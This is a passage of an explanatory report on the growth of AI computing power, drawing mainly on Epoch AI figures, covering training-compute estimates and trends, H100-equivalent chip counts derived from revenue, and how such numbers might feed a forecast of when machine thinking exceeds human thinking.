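# AI computing growth and when machine thinking might exceed human thinking

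## The quantities and the question

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised computer chips, and researchers can estimate how many of these chips exist and how much arithmetic they perform. Can such counts tell us when machines will do more thinking than people? Each year developers use four to five times as much computation to train the leading models as the year before, and the world's stock of AI chips multiplies by about two and a half to three. The human population grows by less than one per cent a year. If a single scale fits both kinds of thinking, the machine total must eventually overtake the human total unless the growth stops first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk have both predicted when this will happen.

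Most of the figures in this debate come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Companies disclose only part of what they buy and build, so nearly all the figures are estimates. They measure arithmetic, and converting an amount of arithmetic into an amount of thinking requires a further argument.

### Computation, training and inference

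A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is the unit for a total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the unit for a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse because chipmakers write the rate as "FLOPS", so that one teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, while researchers often write "FLOPs" as an ordinary plural. The amount of computation a chip does equals its peak speed multiplied by the time it runs and by its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed it achieves in use.

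Companies use AI computation mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and during training computers repeatedly run text through the model and adjust those numbers until it predicts the text well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and every token requires computation. A developer trains a model once and may then run it billions of times.

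Of the two, inference is the part that resembles thinking. Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, affects how capable the model is, while inference compute determines how much work it does once trained. The same chips can do either job, so the split can't be worked out from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about evenly between inference on one side and research and training on the other, with a larger share going to research and training in 2024.

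By convention, training compute covers only the final run that produces a model and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, counting experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

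### The H100 as a yardstick

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the enormous numbers of simple operations that training and inference need, most of which can run at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has the Trainium series. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and has become the standard for comparing other chips.

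An H100's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. As a rough rule, a chip runs twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits (binary digits). NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the work because many of the numbers are zero. According to a footnote on the NVIDIA datasheet, the speeds are half as high without sparsity. Most forecasters want this "dense" speed, which is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and about 1,980 trillion in 8-bit, so copying the larger figures from the product page would overstate the speed they need by a factor of two.

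Precision also affects growth rates. Chips got faster partly because common number formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further. Other things being equal, a growth rate that includes this gain will overstate future growth in chip speed.

AI accelerators differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). For each type of chip, it divides the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

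An H100e rating describes a chip's theoretical speed. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from its memory or from neighbouring chips, so two chips with the same rating can produce tokens at quite different rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Here the growth in theoretical speed understates the growth in useful output, which presumably matters more for forecasting machine thinking.

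### Growth factors and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same number in every period of equal length. The growth factor is that number for one year, so 5× means five times as much a year later. Some sources give a doubling time instead. For a growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 gives the time for a tenfold increase.

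| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 2.5 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |

Annual growth factors that look similar produce very different results within a few years. After five years, a quantity that grows 2.5× a year is about 98 times its starting size, while one that grows 3× a year is 243 times its starting size and one that grows 5× a year is 3,125 times. Much of the disagreement between forecasts can therefore come from the growth factor each forecaster chose, which often depends on the quantity they were looking at.

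### The largest run, the stock and the new capacity

"AI compute" can mean at least three different things. The fastest-growing is the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The largest run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Grok 4 still holds the record mainly because there is little public data on the leading companies' runs after early 2025, rather than because growth has paused. An outside guess in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly two and a half times as much as Grok 4.

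The installed stock is all the AI chips in operation at a given time. It measures a speed, so it belongs with FLOP/s, where a training run is an amount in FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has a reference figure of about 16 million H100e for the end of 2025, after a year in which the stock roughly tripled. Another year of growth at 2.5× to 3× would bring it to somewhere between 40 and 48 million at the end of 2026. (Readers will also meet the figure of 20 million for late 2025, and it turns up in two senses. Chipmakers had by then shipped about 20 million physical AI chips, and those chips had a combined speed of about 20 million H100e. The match is a coincidence of that moment, and as newer chips are faster it will not last.)

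The largest known training run, Grok 4, took a small fraction of the computation the world's chips could do in a year. The stock of sixteen million H100e has a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and at that speed it would do Grok 4's training computation in about four and a half hours. A day might be a fairer estimate, because real utilisation is well below the peak and much training happens in 16-bit. A developer can enlarge a training run by using more of the chips it already has or by running it for longer, and neither adds to the world's stock. The 5× figure therefore shouldn't be read as the growth rate of machine thinking, and the stock is a better starting point for estimating it.

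Even the total stock of AI computing power is too broad a measure of machine thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of it at the end of 2025. Some of the rest runs other companies' language models, and some is used to choose the advertisements and posts people see on social media. The total amount of machine thinking depends on whether its definition includes choosing advertisements and posts.

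New capacity is what chipmakers add in a given period, usually a quarter. The company figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales, add up to about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025, with nearly two thirds from Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, after the first ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. If that pace held, chipmakers added around 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

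The stock is the sum of all past additions, so the growth rates of the two are linked. If quarterly additions had always grown at a steady 2.5× a year, the stock would also grow at 2.5× and would be a little under five times the latest quarter's additions. For the end of 2025, this gives about 22 million H100e, close to the 20 million in the sales record. The real total is a bit lower because additions before the 2023 rush were smaller than a steady trend would imply. For the same reason, the stock has lately grown somewhat faster than additions, so figures of 2.5× for additions and 3× for the stock can both be right. Steady growth of 2.5× a year also means that 60% of the stock is less than a year old.

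A single quarter's growth is a poor guide to the trend. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the computing power it shipped in the second. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, and that the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models, which made the average chip about a fifth faster. If shipments doubled every quarter, they would grow 16× a year.

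### From chips to a date

A crossover date is the date when AI thinking, by some stated measure, first exceeds human thinking. Forecasting one from chip counts takes six steps, and an error in any step carries through to the date.

1. Measure growth. The forecaster picks a quantity, collects past values and fits a growth factor to them. For a comparison of total amounts of thinking the quantity should be the stock, or the part of it that runs inference, and the training-run figure should stay out of it.

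2. Count the stock. Chips that a company has bought may wait months for installation, which is why estimates for the end of 2025 run from 12 million H100e in operation to 20 million sold. That sounds like a serious gap. At 2.5× a year it moves the crossover date by less than seven months.

3. Test whether growth can last. A fitted trend describes the past, and further growth needs factories, electricity, buildings and somebody willing to pay for them. The further off the crossover date, the more of the forecast rests on this step.

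4. Convert chips to human-equivalents. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that a stated method treats as equal to one person's thinking or work. A forecaster might compare a chip's FLOP/s with an estimate for the brain, or compare tokens with the words that pass through a person's mind, or ask how many workers it would take to do the same tasks. Nothing guarantees that these agree. The last column of the table gives the price of disagreement: at 2.5× a year, each factor of ten between two methods shifts the date by two and a half years, and a factor of a thousand shifts it by seven and a half.

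5. Project. The forecaster divides the human total by the present AI total and works out how long the growth from the first step, with whatever slowdown the third step calls for, would take to close the gap. If AI now did one per cent of the thinking that humans do, steady growth of 2.5× a year would close the gap in about five years, and 5× would do it in just under three.

6. Judge what the result means. The sum treats every unit of machine thinking as interchangeable with every other, and with a unit of the human kind. A million copies of one model that answer the same question a million times would count in full, although a million people who did so would add little to what anyone knows.

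## Estimating training compute and its growth rate

The figure of 5× a year for the largest training runs is based on estimates of individual runs, few of which developers have confirmed. Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train each model, plots the estimates against release dates and fits a line through them. The resulting growth factor can range from about 3× to nearly 10× a year, depending on which models and years are included and which type of line is fitted.

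### Two ways to estimate a run

One way is to count the arithmetic. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is six FLOP per parameter per token:

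training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula uses only the parameters active for a given token.

The other way is to count what the chips did:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

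Utilisation is usually the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. The values in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* range more widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. An estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of about two even when everything else about the run is known, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

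The inputs to both formulas are public for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The larger version had 213 million parameters. The researchers trained it on eight Nvidia P100 chips for three and a half days, in 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. They estimated each chip's speed at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s.

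| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chips and time, 30% utilisation | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chips and time, 50% utilisation | 11.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chips and time, no allowance for utilisation | 23 × 10¹⁸ |

The short formula gives a higher figure than the layer-by-layer count because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up a word takes no arithmetic. These tables are a tiny part of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the short formula works better for large models. The chip formula agrees almost exactly with the layer-by-layer count at 30% utilisation and gives 1.6 times that count at 50%. The Google researchers published the last figure in the table, which is more than three times the layer-by-layer count.

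Estimates for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret, often depend on leaks. According to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30–50% utilisation the run would have taken between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to utilisation of about a third.

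Two counting conventions can make comparisons between sources misleading. Some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two, as chipmakers do. Epoch AI also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can record about twice as much training compute with the same chips in the same time.

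### When nothing has leaked

When Epoch AI knows neither a model's parameter count nor the chips used to train it, it has estimated training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

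Training methods improve, so newer models score higher for the same compute, and the curve will tend to overestimate how much they used. Epoch AI also does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on the compute used in that process. Most leading models now reason this way, so the fallback no longer works for the models that developers disclose least about.

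Epoch AI has published two different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores, while the table behind its long-run trend gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times as much. A gap of that size is within the stated uncertainty. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" and a factor of 31 for "speculative". It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

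Errors this large have little effect on the estimated growth rate if they are unrelated to date, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel when Epoch AI fits a line through hundreds of models. But an error that grows over time biases the rate. If the estimates were accurate at the start of a four-year period but three times the true values by the end, real growth of 3.8× per year would look like 5×.

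### Fitting the trend

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute. If C is a model's training compute and t its release date in years, the line is

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

and the growth factor is 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.60 means 4× a year and a slope of 0.70 means 5×. Epoch AI picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data points, the usual method of linear regression.

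The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. "Notable" models are those with a highly cited paper, a record benchmark result, historical importance or many users. Frontier models are those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out, even if dozens of models have since used more.

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its list of models, as long as the original list and with repeats allowed, and fits the line again. It does this a thousand times and takes the middle 90% of the resulting growth factors as the interval. The interval shows how much the growth factor depends on which models happen to be in the database. It does not account for an error common to all the recent estimates or for a poor choice of line.

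### Where "4–5×" comes from

The range comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study, which used 333 estimates of training compute for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. An analysis two years earlier had only 98.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
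| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

(Epoch AI labels the last interval 90% in one place and 80% in another. The others are 90% intervals.)

The "4–5×" figure is thus a judgement based on several overlapping results. The 9.5× for language models is an outlier, which Epoch AI explains as catching up. Language models were small compared with the largest AI systems in 2017. They grew very fast until about the time of GPT-3 in 2020, when they became the largest systems themselves, and then slowed to the pace of the frontier. Growth rates at the leading companies also loosely fit the range: 5.3× for OpenAI, 4.9× for Google DeepMind and 7.1× for Meta.

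Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers had been using far less compute than was available, so once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build and cost much more. If that is right, the faster growth before 2018 was a one-off and a forecaster should leave it out.

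Later updates have stayed close to the 2024 results. Using 428 notable models, Epoch AI now finds that training compute has grown 4.7× a year since 2010, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Its current dashboard figure, the 5× a year since 2020 given earlier, is based on the five largest language models at any time instead of ten. Epoch AI estimates the total increase since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, that increase takes about 5.7 years, so the total would cover growth only from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025.

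### How the choices move the answer

The estimated growth factor depends little on how many top models count as the frontier. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every number from 5 to 20, and the factor stayed between 5.15× and 5.44×.

Changing the definition of a frontier model affects the estimate much more. In 2022 Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if its training compute was far enough above the average for models of about the same date. On the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7× instead of 5.3×.

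The start date has an even larger effect. Training compute for frontier models grew 6.9× a year from 2010 to mid-2020, and 4.2× a year from 2018 on. For notable models as a whole, growth instead sped up, from 3.2× a year up to mid-2020 to 4.4× a year from February 2022, although the second figure has an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. The growth rates of both groups fall within 4–5× a year mainly in the recent period, so a forecaster who uses that range should base it on that period rather than on the whole record since 2010.

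An estimate that starts from a small model can give almost any growth factor. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites *New York Times* figures for OpenAI's GPT series, which rise from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is a fifty-million-fold increase in eight years, or about 9× a year. But GPT-1 was tiny for its time and used less than a hundredth of the training compute of Google's largest translation system two years earlier. Epoch AI had the same problem in 2024, when the five main GPT models gave a growth rate of 10.9× a year, with an interval of 4× to 63×.

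AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind programs that learned the board game Go largely by playing against themselves, used far more training compute than anything else from 2017 in the 2024 data. Epoch AI left them out because it considered them untypical of machine learning, since most of their computation went into simulating games. It reported that including them lowers growth after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×, because two very high points just before 2018 make the trend line steeper before that date and flatter after it.

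The choice of line matters here as well. Epoch AI tried two kinds of break in the trend, one where the slope changes but the lines meet, and one where the level can also jump.

| Frontier growth after the break | AlphaGo models included | AlphaGo models left out |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changes, lines meet | 3.3× (2.8–4.1×) | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) |
| Slope changes, level can jump | 4.4× (3.7–5.3×) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0×) |

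Epoch AI chooses between such fits using a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra complexity. With the AlphaGo models included, the fit with a jump scores better, so 4.4× is better supported than the 3.3× that Epoch AI highlighted. The two outliers therefore seem to affect the growth estimate less than they first appear to.

The 2024 exclusion of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers may no longer be needed. Epoch AI's current table lists their training compute as 6.5 × 10²⁰ and 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth and a twentieth of the figure for Google's 2016 translation system. On those estimates, they would still rank fifth and tenth by training compute among models up to October 2017, but neither would be an outlier. A new fit of the trend should use the current values rather than repeat the exclusion.

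### Checking the trend against later models

Epoch AI also tested the range by "retrodiction", or predicting past events. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and asked how large the biggest model should have been on later dates. The last row of the table extends the test to Grok 4, which came out more than a year after the data for the 2024 study ended.

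| Model | Release | Predicted at 4× (FLOP) | Predicted at 5× (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 11 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

All three estimates fall between the two predictions. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra this is a weak test, because the range was derived from data that included both models. A forecaster in 2020 had only the trends up to GPT-3, which Epoch AI points out would have suggested annual growth of anywhere from 3× to 7×. For Gemini Ultra, that gives a prediction between about 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model's estimated compute falls within this twentyfold range, but the range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

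Grok 4 is a fairer test. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 4.3× a year, nearer the lower end of the range. It fell short of 5× partly because GPT-3 was a high starting point, with nearly three times as much compute as any earlier language model. Measured from the previous record holder, Google's Meena of January 2020, growth to Grok 4 was 4.7× a year. This kind of evidence can barely distinguish 4× from 5×.

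### How well the trend is known now

The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in September 2026, is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, which it inferred from what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how far it had scaled up. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours would require 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range, or 29% in 8-bit arithmetic.

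The later and larger figure, for GPT-6 Astra, is nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice that of Grok 4. If the record had kept growing from Grok 4 at 4–5× a year, it would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-October 2026, when the *New York Times* published its figures. If these figures are right, the largest run with a public estimate is about a third as large as the trend implies. Growth may have slowed, or someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

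We can't tell which from public data. In Epoch AI's trend table, no model after Grok 4 has enough training compute to enter the top ten, and the latest entry, regardless of size, dates from September 2025. The recent part of the frontier trend depends on three models, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, each with at least four times the compute of any model outside this group. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are both from xAI, and Epoch AI has two very different estimates for GPT-4.5. The fitted line would look the same even if growth had halved in late 2025.

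In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for the audit, so the proportions may not hold for all models. The compute figures came from Epoch AI, directly or through Our World in Data, so the audit largely measures the coverage of a single database.

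The missing models are not a random sample, since the strongest models are closed and the gap is therefore at the frontier. Costa argues that an analyst who treats them as random turns the companies' disclosure habits into a statistical assumption. The gap also makes it harder to relate compute to ability. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

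Developers have started to release a little more information about training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread from December, quotes Anthropic as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them considerably less. The statement concerns Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Training Grok 4 took five times as much compute as 10²⁶ FLOP. So at least one leading developer has produced top models with far less training compute than the record, and the growth of the record is a poor guide to how much a typical leading model requires.

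Anthropic's statement also shows how far off a careful outsider can be. Vladimir Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶. Nesov had also put Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and notes in a reply that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. For Anthropic's next large run, Nesov has lowered the expected figure from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because the new figure assumes 16-bit instead of 8-bit training.

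Epoch AI earlier extrapolated from its trends to project around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Less than a month before that date, its trend table lists three. Most of the others, if they exist, are closed models without a compute estimate, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the forecast was accurate.

### What counts as one run

Even with full disclosure, it would be hard to define a training run. In 2020 this was easy, because a developer trained a model once on a large body of text and released the result. That stage is now called pretraining, and much of the improvement since then has come from the stages after it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.2's pretrained model was little better at predicting text than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.2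 was nevertheless far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

In reinforcement learning, the main method of that later stage, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens the model generates, each token kept requires 26 FLOP per parameter, over four times what the short formula gives. Developers rarely publish how many tokens the model generates or how many they train on. The chip formula doesn't need these numbers, but it does need an estimate of chip utilisation,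 which tends to be lower while a model is generating text.

This issue led Epoch AI to set the AlphaGo programs aside. Language models now get a growing part of their training in a similar way, so the issue is no longer limited to two Go programs.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, makes the boundary of training compute even harder to draw. If the model that writes the text has ten times as many active parameters as the model that learns from it, writing a token takes 20 FLOP for each active parameter of the smaller model, while training on it takes six. Most of the computation then happens outside the smaller model's training run. If the developer trains five models on the same text, it is also unclear whether to count the full amount for each, a fifth of it or nothing. Epoch AI's rule is to include the compute of any pretrained model that the developer builds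 on, and to record fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. This rule doesn't settle how to count the compute used to write text with a different model.

Developers also keep pretraining a model after its first release and sell later snapshots under new version numbers. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. One long run can then appear as several models, each of which includes the compute of those before it. When Epoch AI counts models above a compute threshold, it tries to avoid double counting by including only those with a new training run, but an outsider may not be able to tell a new run from a continued one.

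Whether training compute has grown at all can depend on which of these definitions is used. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 in February 2025 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 five months later. xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch that it had used the same amount of pretraining compute for both models. The increase came from reinforcement learning, so a series that counted only pretraining would show no growth.

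## Counting the world's AI chips

Developers now disclose less about their training runs, but outsiders have learned more about the world's stock of AI chips. Most large chipmakers report their revenue every quarter, though few publish how many AI chips they have sold. Epoch AI therefore uses the revenue to estimate how many chips were sold.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so errors about Nvidia matter most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation with five steps:

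1. Take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, which the company reports separately from its networking equipment. It was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next year and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025.
2. Divide this revenue among chip models, mainly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They put the new Blackwell generation at nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025, for example.
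3. Estimate the average price of each model from press and analyst reports.
4. Divide revenue by price to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply the number of chips by the model's H100e rating.

Nvidia's revenue from the B300 was about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At a price of about $43,000 per chip, that implies sales of 541,000 chips. A B300 has 2.53 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

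The second step matters because the computing power a dollar buys varies widely by chip. The table uses Epoch AI's approximate prices. For Google's TPUs, the price is what Google pays its supplier, and for Amazon's Trainium2 it is roughly what the chip costs Amazon.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $25,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | 68,000 |
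| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | 59,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| Google TPUv6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 230,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 190,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | 170,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | 38,000 |

If Epoch AI attributed $1 billion of Nvidia's revenue to the H100 when it came from the B200, its count would be too low by 28,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

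Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would add about 0.9 million H100e, or around 5% of the world total at the time. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI adjusted its assumed prices in response to Huang's figures. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug had pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised those prices slightly, which lowered the estimate.

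Epoch AI has less information about the other designers. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and related equipment in 2025. Roughly 65% of this came from custom AI chips, and perhaps 90% of that from Google, so Google spent around $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and at a gross margin of 60% it would sell for $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $12,500, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean Google got 50% more chips for the same money.

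Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. AMD said its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI divides this revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many were sold. Epoch AI has no revenue figure for Huawei, so it combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips. The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes how many units it sells, and Epoch AI subtracts the small chips that aren't meant for data centres. The total for all six designers is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than half of it during that year.

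### From sold to running

Nvidia may record revenue when a server manufacturer buys a chip, before it reaches a data centre. Installation takes more time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from the hardware. By late 2025 it took only weeks.

Epoch AI has no direct count of the chips in operation, so it estimates the number from total sales up to an earlier date. If the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. When the stock grows by a factor of g each year and the lag is L years, the running stock is the sold stock divided by g^L. At 2.5× growth a year, the running stock is about a fifth smaller than the sold stock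 with a one-quarter lag, and more than a third smaller with a two-quarter lag.

A constant lag doesn't change the growth rate. The running stock grows faster than sales for a while if installation speeds up, as it did at CoreWeave, and more slowly if companies have to wait for electricity or buildings. A one-quarter lag is a reasonable middle assumption, so 16 million H100e is the best starting figure for a forecast from the end of 2025, with 12 and 20 million as alternatives.

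The latest figures run to the middle of 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com about Epoch AI's November results, reports that the 8-bit computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6× from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Starting from about 12 million H100e, that makes about 31 million sold by mid-2026. About 25 million of these would have been running by then if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, and 20 million if it is two. If chipmakers then added about 9 million in the third quarter, as the trend suggests, total sales reached roughly 40 million by the end of September. With a one-quarter lag, all 40 million will be running at the end of 2026.

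### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published at least five growth rates for AI chips. They measure different things, but journalists and forecasters often quote them as competing estimates of the same quantity.

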